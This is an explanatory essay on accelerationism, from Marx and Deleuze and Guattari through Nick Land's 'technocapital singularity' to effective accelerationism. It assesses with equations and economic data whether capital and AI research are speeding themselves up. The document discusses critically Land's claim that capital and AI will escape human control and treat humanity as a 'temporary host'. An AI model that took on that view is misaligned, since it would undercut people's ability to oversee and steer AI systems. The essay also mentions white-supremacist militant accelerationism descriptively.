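# Accelerationism as a philosophy of technology

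## Where accelerationism came from and what the word means

Accelerationism is a family of views in political philosophy and the philosophy of technology. Accelerationists think that capitalism and technology drive each other's growth, and that society should intensify this growth instead of restraining it. They disagree about nearly everything else, including why society should do this. Some expect capitalism to give way to a different kind of society if it is pushed hard enough. Others want capitalism to continue indefinitely.

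Writers on the subject usually count three waves of accelerationism. A few French philosophers set out the idea in the early 1970s, a circle at the University of Warwick in England radicalised it in the 1990s, and it got its name during a revival that began on blogs in the late 2000s. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a pro-technology movement that began online in 2022, adopted the word and some of the Warwick ideas.

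### Two ancestor passages

Accelerationists trace their idea to two short texts. Nick Land, the English philosopher who was at the centre of the Warwick circle, quotes both in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017).

The older text is the end of *On the Question of Free Trade*, a speech Karl Marx gave to the Democratic Association of Brussels on 9 January 1848. Britain had repealed the Corn Laws, its duties on imported grain, in 1846, and English manufacturers wanted to promote free trade abroad. According to the libcom archive's introduction to the speech, Marx had asked to speak at a free trade congress in Brussels at the end of 1847, but the congress closed before his turn came.

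Marx spent nearly all of the speech attacking the free traders, whose freedom he called "the freedom of capital to crush the worker". They promised workers cheap bread. Marx answered that wages fall when bread gets cheaper, so the gain goes to employers as profit, and he quoted David Ricardo, the economist the free traders most admired, in support. He didn't expect growth to help either. He argued that as capital grows, employers buy machinery that lets anyone do what only skilled people could do before, so more workers compete for each job. In 1829, he said, 36 Manchester factories employed 1,088 cotton spinners. By 1841 they employed 448, who tended 53,353 more spindles than the 1,088 had.

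In the last paragraph, Marx nevertheless voted for free trade. He thought tariffs were no real alternative, because countries use them to build up large-scale industry, which then depends on the world market anyway. Free trade would at least remove the duties that workers might wrongly blame for their misery, and leave them facing their employers as a class. He supported it "in this revolutionary sense alone", because he thought it pushed the conflict between the classes to its extreme and so hastened revolution.

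So Marx backed free trade because he expected the damage it did to end in revolution. Without that expectation, the speech contains almost no argument for free trade. Events over the next twenty years counted against his expectation. Revolutions broke out on the Continent within weeks, but Britain, which had just taken a major step towards free trade, had none, and its commerce boomed.

The other text comes from *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. Much of the book attacks psychoanalysis, which they think confines desire to the family. In the passage that accelerationists quote, Deleuze and Guattari ask which path is the revolutionary one. The economist Samir Amin had advised poor countries to withdraw from the world market, which they liken to the economic policy of fascism. They ask whether it might be better to go further into the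 movement of the market instead. They borrow a phrase from Friedrich Nietzsche, "accelerate the process", and add that "we haven't seen anything yet".

In a note in *The Will to Power*, Nietzsche called the levelling of European man a great process that nobody should hold back and that one should even speed up. Critical Legal Thinking's *Deleuze and the Accelerationists* stresses how much Deleuze and Guattari owed to Nietzsche, by way of Deleuze's earlier book *Nietzsche and Philosophy*.

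The passage is more tentative than its later fame suggests, since it consists largely of questions, with a "perhaps" in the middle. In *Malign Velocities*, a book against accelerationism, the British critical theorist Benjamin Noys (2014) concedes that the passage is one extreme moment in a work that also points in other directions, and that Deleuze and Guattari wanted to dissolve capitalism, not strengthen it. Marx expected conflict to break the system, but Deleuze and Guattari thought that societies feed on their own contradictions and crises, a claim that Matt Colquhoun quotes in *Nowhere Fast*, his history of the movement. If that is right, making things worse will not bring capitalism down. They hoped instead to speed up the release of desires that capitalism sets loose and then has to recapture. Land combines the two passages and concludes that there is no difference between intensifying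 capitalism and destroying it, which neither passage says.

Other French philosophers soon tried to go further than Deleuze and Guattari. Jean-François Lyotard, in *Libidinal Economy* (1974), objected that they still imagined a desire that stood outside capitalism and could be turned against it. He denied that any such desire existed, and claimed that English factory workers had enjoyed the destruction of their bodies and their villages. He lost most of his friends on the left over the remark, and later called the work his "evil book". Jean Baudrillard, in *Symbolic Exchange and Death* (1976), replied to all of them that only death escaped the system. In Noys's reading, each author accuses the others of clinging to some way out of capitalism, until nobody can tell a radical strategy from the strategy of capital itself. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who says that the way out of capitalism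 is through it, because they need some test for whether we are getting out or only going deeper.

### Feedback and deterritorialization

Land restated the French idea in the language of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. In negative feedback, a system's output works against the change that triggered it. For example, a thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the heating on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer, which keeps the room near that temperature. In positive feedback, the output strengthens its own cause. When a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, it picks up a faint sound, the loudspeaker plays it back louder, and the microphone picks it up again, until within a second or so the room fills with a howl.

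If each turn of a feedback loop multiplies a disturbance by a fixed positive number *k*, then after *n* turns a disturbance of size *d* becomes *d* × *kⁿ*. The disturbance shrinks if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1. With *k* = 0.5, a disturbance of 4 falls to 2, then to 1, and after ten turns is about 0.004. With *k* = 1.5, it grows to 6, then to 9, and after ten turns is about 231. The formula puts no limit on this growth, but in practice something always changes *k*, as when an amplifier reaches its maximum volume or a fire runs out of fuel.

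Land holds that commerce and industry form a runaway loop. Trade pays for machines, and machines make more goods to trade. Anything that slows the loop, such as a tariff or a labour law, works like a thermostat. He also makes the much larger claim that the loop has no purpose beyond its own growth and that humanity does not control it.

He also ties feedback to two terms from Deleuze and Guattari: deterritorialization, the loosening of fixed social forms, and reterritorialization, the fixing of new ones. Marx's speech contains a good example of both. English hand-loom weavers had a skilled trade with a wage to match until the power loom undercut them. By the workers' reckoning that Marx reports, their pay fell from 28 shillings a week to 5 between 1815 and 1843. Deterritorialization here was the loosening of the ties that had held a weaver to one craft, and often to one village. Reterritorialization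 came with the discipline of the mills. Marx describes private factory codes that fined workers for sitting down, whispering or arriving a few moments late, and owners who set the factory clock forward to catch more latecomers.

For Deleuze and Guattari, deterritorialization and reterritorialization belong together. As Noys summarises them, capitalism never releases anything without fixing it again somewhere else, above all in the family. Land keeps only deterritorialization, which he writes "is the only thing accelerationism has ever really talked about". He treats whatever holds it back as merely a brake on capitalism, not part of it.

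If capitalism loosens and fixes at the same time, then speeding it up should produce more of both, and there is no reason to expect a final release. Land's argument works only if the fixing comes from outside capitalism. The mills are a difficult case for him because the owners who brought in the machines also set the fines.

### Warwick, the CCRU and Land's turn to the right

Land began lecturing in continental philosophy at Warwick in 1987. Robin Mackay, who met him there as an undergraduate in 1992, recalled that Land put his whole being into his work and could make philosophy seem urgent, "a toolkit for escaping from everything dismal". Land and Sadie Plant, a cyberfeminist philosopher, founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), a collective of staff and students. Its members included Mark Fisher, later a well-known cultural critic, and Iain Hamilton Grant, who translated Lyotard's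 *Libidinal Economy* into English.

The group read Deleuze and Guattari alongside William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* and films such as *Blade Runner*, and it drew as much on jungle, a fast style of British dance music, as on books. At a conference in 1996, Land lay on the ground croaking into a microphone while Mackay played jungle records. The members called their writing "theory-fiction". It mixes philosophical argument with science fiction, so readers cannot always tell which claims the author would defend. Land's essay "Meltdown" (1994), which describes the Earth as captured by a "technocapital singularity", belongs to this period, as does the word *hyperstition*, which means an idea that becomes true partly because people believe it.

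Noys first read this work in the 1990s, while he was writing a thesis on Georges Bataille, a French philosopher on whom Land had published a book. He jokingly called it "Deleuzian Thatcherism" because Land and his colleagues wanted to let market forces run until capital itself lost control of them, and the British right of the time also talked of dissolving the state. The Warwick writers dropped the French concern with who would make the revolution. Fisher later described their outlook as an exuberant anti-politics that celebrated the irrelevance of human agency.

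Land resigned from Warwick in 1998, but the CCRU kept meeting under his leadership as its interests drifted towards numerology and the occult. In the early 2000s, after what he described as perhaps a year of fanatical amphetamine abuse, Land had a breakdown and disappeared from public view, and the group came to an end.

He re-emerged in Shanghai as a right-wing political writer. In the 2010s he became one of the main theorists of the Dark Enlightenment, or neoreaction, a movement that rejects democracy and social equality and would prefer chief executives to run states like companies. He argues that voters favour short-term benefits, so democratic and egalitarian policies delay technological growth. He has also written on race, and Colquhoun calls him a proponent of scientific racism.

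Land's later politics only partly follow from his thinking at Warwick. In an account that Colquhoun quotes, the philosopher Ray Brassier, who knew Land's work at first hand, says that Land once named militant feminists as the only revolutionaries left. Over the years, by this account, Land stopped believing that anyone could carry out a revolution and was left endorsing only impersonal processes. That position is close to hostility to democracy, since voters can slow such processes. But to get from one to the other, one must also believe that a state under a chief executive would slow them less, and such a ruler might have strong reasons to hold back any technology that threatened his position. Land's racial theories are further removed. He connects them to his account of capital by claiming that capitalism selects people for traits such as high IQ, but no theory of feedback can establish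 a claim about human heredity.

### How the tendency got its name

The term "accelerationism" came from an opponent, Noys. In his blog post *Accelerationism* (20 October 2008), he said he had coined it, unless someone else had proposed it without his knowledge. He quoted a passage from his then-unpublished book that describes accelerationism as an exotic form of *la politique du pire*, the politics of "the worse the better". On this view, if capitalism generates the forces that will dissolve it, radicals should radicalise capitalism. Noys preferred the critic Walter Benjamin's suggestion that revolutions might be the human race reaching for the emergency brake.

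Noys used the word online in 2008 and in print in 2010, in his book *The Persistence of the Negative*. Many accounts give the later date because of the book. One is *Accelerated Times?*, an official summary of Noys's research by his employer, the University of Chichester, though it mentions that he had already taken part in debates on blogs. *A Marxist heresy?* (Cunningham, 2015) also dates the name to the book.

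The name had already appeared in Roger Zelazny's science-fiction novel *Lord of Light* (1967), where a faction called the Accelerationists wants to share with ordinary people the technology that a ruling caste keeps for itself. Noys had read the novel but forgotten the word, and in 2014 he attributed his reuse of it to the unconscious, which "as usual, works in mysterious ways."

His definition annoyed several of the people it was meant to describe. Fisher protested in 2013 that accelerationists wanted to speed up only those desires and processes that capitalism produces and "cannot contain", not every capitalist process in the hope of a terminal crisis. Peter Wolfendale, another participant in the blog debates, answered a similar description in 2014 by saying that nobody had ever held such a position. This may be a fair defence of his friends, but it is too strong as a historical claim,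 because Marx's vote for free trade comes very close to that position and accelerationists themselves keep quoting it. Mackay and Armen Avanessian, who edited an anthology of accelerationist writing in 2014, chose a milder formula, reproduced on the online arts wiki Monoskop. In their version, one should meet the crimes and absurdities of capitalism with a progressive attitude towards the elements that make it up.

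### Left, right and unconditional

By then the revival had divided. In e-flux in 2013, Alex Williams still called Land the key figure in the new discussions. But that same year he and Nick Srnicek published a manifesto for a left accelerationism that would take over the technology capitalism had built and direct it towards a society beyond capitalism. Their motive was practical. In Fillip's *speed trials*, an interview with the two, Srnicek named the financial crisis of 2008 as the key moment. The radical left had no strategy for the worst crisis in seventy years, and protest movements such as Occupy Wall Street either fell apart quickly or failed to find a politics that could spread.

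Land became the chief representative of right accelerationism, whose supporters want the market process to run faster and see nothing beyond it. In his 2017 essay he dismissed the left version, arguing that capital is whatever feeds social and technological acceleration. Anything that fed it would therefore be capital, so a left accelerationism could never get started. This makes his conclusion true by definition, but Srnicek and Williams could accept his use of the word "capital" and still ask the questions they had raised about who should own the machines and what they should be for.

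Unconditional accelerationism appeared online at about the same time. Its adherents attach neither a left-wing nor a right-wing programme to the process, and they use the term "anti-praxis" for their refusal to assume that political action can steer it. Land welcomed them in 2017 as the heirs of the movement. Readers have often equated anti-praxis with his 2013 advice, "Do nothing". *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism*, from the blog Xenogothic, rejects that reading and instead offers a line from Deleuze about making oneself worthy of the process. It is hard to say what a person who accepted this would do differently.

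Militant accelerationism, a different doctrine with the same name, is a white-supremacist programme for provoking the collapse of society through terrorism, murder and sabotage so that an all-white state can replace it. It grew out of American neo-Nazi circles of the 1970s and James Mason's newsletter *Siege*, and owes nothing to French philosophy. The word "accelerationism" probably reached these groups in the 2010s through the overlap between neoreaction and the wider online far right. It became notorious on 15 March 2019, when a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Colquhoun notes that the word occurs only once in the killer's 87-page manifesto, yet from then on press coverage of the term was mostly about terrorism. Both doctrines can include the idea that things must get worse before they get better. But militant accelerationists have no theory of capitalism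 and technology as a single growing process, and Land is indifferent to the race war they hope for; he expects technology to change human beings so thoroughly that present racial divisions will look trivial.

### A corpse with living questions

*The Corpse of Accelerationism* (Noys, 2025), the preface to a new edition of *Malign Velocities*, defines accelerationism as a cultural movement that embraces technology and abstract thought to reach a society after capitalism. Noys, who named the movement, finds very few accelerationists left by that definition. The passions of the early 2010s have cooled, the left-wing strand has become more sober, and the blogs and social media platforms where the movement was active have decayed.

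Noys blames accelerationism's decline on a failure to think critically about technology. He says accelerationists were right to question the technophobia of parts of the left, but largely replaced it with its mirror image. Debates over large language models show that people still face the questions accelerationists raised about how far machines should replace human beings and who should control the machines. Noys thinks that talk of merging with technology only hides the question of control.

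Noys's own evidence does not fit well with the word "corpse", as he half admits when he calls rumours of the movement's demise exaggerated. He names two places where accelerationism has lately reappeared, far-right violence and the upper levels of the corporate world, and takes both as signs of the strength of its right wing. The corporate case is e/acc, whose supporters want AI developed without regulation. They have no interest in a society after capitalism, so Noys's definition excludes them. On the broader definition, the view that people should intensify the joint growth of capitalism and technology, they are accelerationists in the full sense. They also have far more money and political access than anyone at Warwick had.

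## The technocapital singularity and the claim that capitalism is a runaway intelligence

The technocapital singularity is Nick Land's name for the point at which markets and machines improve each other so fast that people no longer direct either. Effective accelerationists took the idea from him, and the investor Marc Andreessen's "techno-capital machine" is an optimistic version derived from it. Land worked on the idea for about twenty-five years, in texts ranging from science-fiction prose to numbered propositions, and never settled on one definition.

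### Land's idea, from 1993 to 2017

In "Machinic Desire" (1993), Land writes that what people take for the history of capitalism is really "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence, which has to assemble itself from the resources of its enemy, humanity. The essay dates from his Warwick years and is collected in *Fanged Noumena* (2011).

Land took an analogy from research on the origin of life. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had suggested that clay crystals were the first things on Earth to copy themselves, and that the components of DNA formed among them and later took over the copying. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Land quotes, thought a similar takeover was now under way. On this analogy, capital depends on people at first, as DNA depended on clay, but can later do without them.

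"Meltdown" (1994) tells the same story as a history. Renaissance rationalism and ocean navigation start a commercial take-off, and the Earth passes through a series of "compression thresholds", which Land dates to 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. The first gap is 256 years, and each later gap is half the one before. If the halving continues, infinitely many thresholds fall before 2012, the year the book's editors give for the singularity in their introduction. Land writes, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." He does not explain what happened in 1756 or 1884, or what he is measuring. The singularity did not arrive in 2012, and it would be unfair to treat theory-fiction as a failed forecast, but the dates show the shape of growth he had in mind.

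Land dropped most of the fiction in 2014. In conference remarks published as *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, he said that this identity was the one question behind all his work of the past twenty years. He meant that capitalism and artificial intelligence are heading for the same end and are therefore fundamentally one process. As evidence, he cited the resemblance between how defenders of free markets talk about spontaneous order and how researchers on complex systems and robotics talk about self-organisation and emergence. The writer Kevin Kelly had already connected the two in his book *Out of Control*. Land also saw a likeness between people who want safeguards around AI and people who want to regulate markets.

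The resemblance is real but proves little. Ant colonies and immune systems also organise themselves without a planner, and nobody takes this as evidence that they and the stock market are heading toward the same end. Land needed a mechanism, and he offered one the same year in "Teleoplexy", an essay in Mackay and Avanessian's anthology *#ACCELERATE#*.

Land starts from the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who described capital as a roundabout way of producing things. A fisherman who spends a week making a net catches nothing that week and far more afterwards. His saving and his tool-making are a single act, so Land treats economics and technology as a single "techonomic" process. The fisherman makes his net to get food, but a modern economy devotes much of its output to making better means of production, which are used to make better ones still. Land thinks that at some point the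 tools become an end in themselves. He calls this twisted purposiveness "teleoplexy" and describes it as "indistinguishable from intelligence". The singularity would come when the price system steered investment into its own automation and improvement. An example could be an investment fund run by software that finds, year after year, that its most profitable purchase is better software for running funds.

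"Teleoplexy" also allows a reading of the invasion from the future in which no cause runs backwards in time. A company's share price depends on forecasts of profits it has not yet earned, and those forecasts help it hire people and buy steel today. In that sense, things that do not yet exist shape the present, much as in the CCRU's notion of hyperstition. Land's argument needs only this, although his earlier writing often seems to claim more.

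### How it differs from other singularities

The British statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. He reasoned that a machine that surpassed every human being at intellectual tasks would design better machines than we can, since design is one of those tasks, and that its successors would do better still. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that an explosion may not follow if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if the machines have to wait for something they cannot supply themselves.

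The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), thought that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and he stressed that nobody could foresee what would follow. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), dated the singularity to 2045. He expected people to merge with their machines and be much better off, and he thought growth would be extremely fast but never infinite.

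All three men wrote about intelligence that people build or acquire. Land argues that the whole commercial economy is improving itself, and that an AI laboratory is just one of the places where this happens. He writes in "Machinic Desire" that AI will not visit us in a software laboratory because we are "being drawn out to it". His claim could be true without Good's, and Good's without his. If a company built a self-improving machine and kept it under control, Good would be right and Land wrong. Trade and industry could also keep accelerating and escape human control without any single superhuman machine, in which case only Land would be right.

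### The argument, premise by premise

Land gives the most compact version in his 2017 introduction. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Commerce and industry excite each other.
2. As this circuit tightens, it depends less and less on anything outside itself. Land writes of "ever greater autonomy, or automation".
3. Whatever sustains the acceleration is capital, and capital is nothing else.
4. So capital has no purpose except its own growth, and mankind is "its temporary host, not its master".

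Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, and the second is somewhat plausible. A Victorian mill owner decided for himself when to buy a loom, whereas software now makes many buying, pricing and lending decisions without human approval. But the word "temporary" in the conclusion assumes that the circuit will go on tightening until it needs no people at all, a forecast that none of the premises supplies. A process can become steadily more automatic for centuries and still stop short of complete independence.

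The image of humanity as a host is much older than Land. Mackay and Avanessian recount in their introduction that Marx wrote in 1858 of workers as conscious organs of an automatic system of machines, and that the novelist Samuel Butler wondered in the 1870s whether people might turn out to be the pollinators of a machine civilisation. In the 1970s the French theorist Jacques Camatte concluded, much as Land would, that capital had become independent of human will, but he advised rejecting everything capitalism had produced and leaving its world. Accepting Land's whole argument therefore does not by itself give a reader a reason to want the process to go faster.

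### What a runaway requires

A simple equation helps to separate several things that accelerationists call "runaway":

dx/dt = *a* · *x*^(1+*e*)

Here *x* is the size of whatever is growing, *a* is its growth rate when *x* equals 1, and *e* measures how the growth rate responds to size. Dividing both sides by *x* gives a growth rate of *a* · *x*^*e*. As *x* grows, this rate stays the same if *e* is zero, rises if *e* is positive, and falls if *e* is negative. The table starts from *x* = 1 with a growth rate of 3 per cent a year.

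| *e* | First doubling | Second doubling | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 28 years | 39 years | Growth continues but keeps slowing |
| 0 | 23 years | 23 years | Steady exponential growth |
| 0.1 | 22 years | 21 years | Infinite after about 333 years |
| 1 | 17 years | 8 years | Infinite after about 33 years |

Every row has positive feedback, since a larger *x* always adds more in a year than a smaller one. A savings account at 3 per cent interest belongs in the second row, and it does not produce a singularity. Land's first premise is therefore not enough for his conclusion, which also requires *e* to stay above zero.

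The dates in "Meltdown" fit the last row. When *e* is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If each of Land's thresholds marks a doubling of some quantity, that quantity follows this curve exactly, growing at about 0.2 per cent a year in 1500 and reaching infinity in 2012. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must fail before then, as some shortage or limit brings *e* down.

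It is also unclear what *x* is. In "Teleoplexy" Land lists complexity, connectivity, efficiency, intelligence and several other things that are supposed to rise together. He concedes that different measures of capital may not coincide and that prices are an unreliable guide. Without a definite *x*, nobody can say whether the process is speeding up, so one has to try the obvious candidates in turn.

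### What the long record shows

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published *Doomsday* in the journal *Science*. They fitted a curve to estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years and found that the growth rate had risen almost in proportion to population, which puts *e* very close to 1. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. It matched the actual population well for a decade or so. But population growth, which peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s, has since fallen below 1 per cent. The formula predicted more than a trillion people by October 2026, when there were a little over eight billion.

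The economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation for the pattern in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). More people have more ideas, better techniques feed more people, and the larger population has still more ideas. He also found a natural experiment in the rising seas at the end of the last ice age, which cut off several populations from each other. By about 1500 the largest landmass, Eurasia with Africa, had the most advanced technology, followed in order of size by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, and the people of tiny Flinders Island had died out.

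If Kremer is right, accelerationists can fairly claim that human history contained a loop with *e* above zero. But the loop worked through population size, and it began many thousands of years before anything that Land would call capitalism. It also broke down under mature capitalism, when richer parents chose to have fewer children.

Critics doubt that the early acceleration was smooth. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson described the same record as a few long stretches of steady growth separated by sudden jumps, such as the arrival of farming and of industry. Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), argued that most population figures for the distant past are too close to guesswork for anyone to tell the two patterns apart. In Hanson's description, *e* is near zero most of the time, and a new jump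 is possible but cannot be predicted from the curve.

Output per person is a more natural measure of capitalism than population. In the United States it has grown at roughly 2 per cent a year since the late nineteenth century, with no lasting acceleration, so *e* has been about zero there too. Even this steady growth took increasing effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others showing that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors required ever more researchers.

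An accelerationist could reasonably answer that the old loop broke because the supply of people stopped responding to wealth. If machines could do research, money could buy more researchers as fast as factories could make chips, and the loop would close again. This answer turns Land's claim about five centuries into a claim about the present that people can test by measurement.

### Whether AI research speeds itself up

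*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by nine economists, examines what it would take for AI progress to accelerate with no further growth in human labour or computing power. It uses the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for this and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, in which capabilities would become infinite in a finite time.

Their *x* is algorithmic efficiency. A training method is twice as efficient as another if it reaches the same ability with half the computing power. By one simple measure, based on the training needed to match the language model GPT-2, efficiency rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Progress accelerates by itself if a 1 per cent rise in existing efficiency speeds up new discoveries by more than 1 per cent, and fizzles out if it speeds them up by less. This percentage equals 1 + *e*.

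Two feedback loops affect whether AI progress can accelerate without outside help. In the first, past discoveries make new ones easier or, more often, harder. In the second, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find better algorithms. The strength of this second loop is the product of its two steps. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first loop contributes 0.4, that a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms makes AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and that a 1 per cent gain in AI capability speeds up research by 0.8 per cent. The total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, below the 1 needed for progress to accelerate without outside help. If the research speed-up were 1.4 per cent instead, the total would be 1.1, which is enough. Because the steps multiply, one weak step weakens the whole loop. If researchers must wait weeks for experiments to finish, a more capable AI may hardly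 speed them up.

Cunningham and colleagues apply their model to the available data and find that self-sustaining acceleration in AI would require research productivity to rise by at least 15 per cent for each one-unit gain in AI capability. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that productivity has risen by about 9 per cent per unit since coding agents appeared. By their estimate, AI had not yet reached the threshold, but the figure has been rising and they do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

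In a July note for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill called the calibration behind these numbers "very loose" and a first draft. They reviewed the bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fade, such as shortages of data or computing power, and did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them.

The AI companies' own figures are more dramatic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude models wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. An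 OpenAI chart reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026) shows that the median OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents cost almost nothing a day in February 2026 and about 600 dollars a day by late August.

Such figures measure how much work people hand over to machines, not how much faster the research goes. A laboratory could stop writing code by hand and still wait just as long for its next good idea. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. Several observers of the field think that agents are so far picking only the low-hanging fruit, meaning the easiest problems. If so, research will look nearly automatic until those problems run out, and people will then have to work on the harder ones.

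Fast progress does not show that AI is speeding itself up. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, analogous to the one epidemiologists use for a disease. It compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones. Progress can be rapid even below 1 if something else drives it, and hardware is the obvious candidate. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the world's total AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. The number can also pass 1 before anybody notices an acceleration, so current growth rates are weak evidence either way.

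Land could object that economists who hold computing power fixed have left out half of his loop, in which sales pay for chips and the chips make better products to sell. The objection is fair, and Cunningham and colleagues do extend their model to let economic output finance more computing power and data. The wider loop may well be stronger than the narrow one. But it also runs through electricity grids, capital markets and regulators, and Cunningham and colleagues think any of these might slow it down.

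They also raise the possibility that AI could become very good at improving AI without becoming much better at the work the rest of the economy needs. Something like Good's intelligence explosion could then begin inside a few laboratories while ordinary commerce carried on at its usual pace. This would be awkward for Land, whose identity thesis requires the two to take off together. Whether they would is currently an open question.

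### Capitalism and its brakes

Deleuze and Guattari thought that capitalism always fixes new social forms as it loosens old ones, whereas Land treats the fixing as a restraint imposed from outside. In his earliest essay on the subject, from 1988, he still treated it as part of capitalism, which he described as a compromise that frees trade and migration while keeping control through the family and the nation-state. Robin Mackay and Ray Brassier, who edited *Fanged Noumena*, explain that he saw this tension as the basic condition of modern Europe.

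In *Akseleracijos ekstazė*, a study of Land's concept of capital, Tuomas (2022) argues that Land later read his French sources selectively. Deleuze and Guattari warned in *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980) that deterritorialization can also do harm, and Land dismissed the warning. Tuomas adds that Deleuze and Guattari describe groups of people freeing themselves from capital, whereas Land describes capital becoming free of people.

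Land's departure from Deleuze and Guattari doesn't prove him wrong, and he has a serious reply in "Teleoplexy". He argues that brakes are secondary, because a governor on a steam engine can only correct motion the engine has already produced. They seem primary to us because we hear only from established institutions. In Land's words, it is "the prison, and not the prisoner, who speaks." He could also concede that capitalism creates some of its own brakes and claim only that each new set is looser than the last. A mill hand, for example, was freer to leave than a serf, and a freelance programmer is freer than a mill hand.

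This reply gets the order right, but it does not show that anyone can remove the brakes without also stopping growth. Many of the fixed forms allow capital to grow in the first place. Investors put money into strangers' companies because the law limits their losses, and banks lend because courts enforce contracts. If a government abolished company law, trade would not speed up. So the *e* in the equation should already include the effect of the brakes, and the record of output per person suggests that this *e* has been close to zero.

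### Capital by definition

Land's case against left accelerationism rests on his third premise, which defines "capital" very broadly. The American government built the atomic bomb in the 1940s and sent men to the moon in the 1960s, and both projects sped up technology enormously. Both count as capital by Land's definition, so the word no longer means private ownership and free markets, and the definition gives no reason to deregulate anything.

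One can defend Land by treating the definition as a discovery about how institutions behave. He writes that markets select for productivity and competitiveness. A socialist state that wanted rapid technological growth would have to reinvest most of what it produced, reward efficiency and keep up with rivals. After some decades, it might behave much like the firms it had replaced. This is plausible, since China has combined Communist rule with markets. But it is a prediction about how states develop under competition, and left accelerationists can look for evidence against it.

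Land himself had left this open three years before he ruled it out. He wrote in "Teleoplexy" that a left accelerationism might take hold of the state to disrupt progress towards the singularity, and that the singularity might be aborted, perhaps in the name of "friendly AI". If these outcomes are possible, whether the left can steer technological growth is a practical question.

### Buyers, owners and courts

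Every business today sells, directly or through other businesses, to people or to governments that people run. Every share ultimately belongs to a person or to an institution that acts for people, and courts decide what owning it means. An economy can be beyond anyone's control and still depend on people, as a traffic jam depends on drivers. Tyler, in *The Future Takes Care of Itself* (2026), thinks that Land exaggerates a historical tendency into an agent, and that his vocabulary of machines then hides labour, law and colonial violence.

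Land has an answer for each kind of dependence. Firms already sell a great deal to other firms, so one can at least imagine automated companies that trade mainly with each other. As for owners, he wrote in 1993 that human ownership was becoming "as vacuously nominal as democratic sovereignty", and pensions held in index funds illustrate what he meant. The law already treats corporations as persons, and in "Teleoplexy" he predicts that courts will fail to recognise the new agents that grow up behind such legal forms. "Meltdown" presents capital's dependence on humans as temporary. It treats capital's remaining human traits as symptoms of "underdevelopment" that capital will shed as it matures, just as DNA shed the clay.

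The clay analogy refutes the lazy version of the objection, which says that capital will always need people because it needs them now. But it shows only that a handover is possible. To complete one, machines would have to take over every function that people now perform for capital, including enforcing debts and settling disputes. Tuomas accepts that automation is real and spreading but finds good reason to doubt that capital has broken away from human beings. Nominal owners are also still owners, since shareholders who never vote receive the dividends and, as citizens, can have the rules of ownership changed. A judge can also freeze a company's bank account even when mistaken about which program runs the company.

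## Effective accelerationism, its tenets and its part in AI politics

The founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") adopted Nick Land's view of capitalism as a runaway intelligence and treated it as good news. Their movement attracted programmers and investors, and by 2026 one of its best-known backers, Marc Andreessen, was among the biggest donors in American politics.

### How the movement formed

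Four people who wrote under the pseudonyms Beff Jezos, bayeslord, zestular and creatine_cycle introduced e/acc in a newsletter in May 2022. The first pseudonym is a joke about Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the name effective accelerationism is a joke about effective altruism, whose members use evidence and calculation to try to work out how to do the most good. Nadia Asparouhova writes in *Tech Strikes Back*, published in The New Atlantis, that Jezos admitted his announcement was partly a prank and that several readers asked what e/acc was supposed to be. The newsletter, as quoted by Studio Dirt, also claimed that the force of technology and markets "cannot be stopped", an idea that Land's readers would have recognised.

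Events in AI then brought the joke an audience. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 more than a thousand people, many of them AI researchers, asked laboratories in an open letter to pause work on more powerful systems for at least six months. Followers of e/acc found it strange that technologists were so afraid of their own work, and spread their response through memes, newsletters and live audio discussions on Twitter. Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in their profiles.

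Asparouhova thinks many people joined e/acc for reasons that had little to do with AI. The public had turned against the technology industry in the late 2010s, and the movement gave founders and engineers a way to be proud of building things again. In an informal Twitter poll, its followers split about evenly between left and right.

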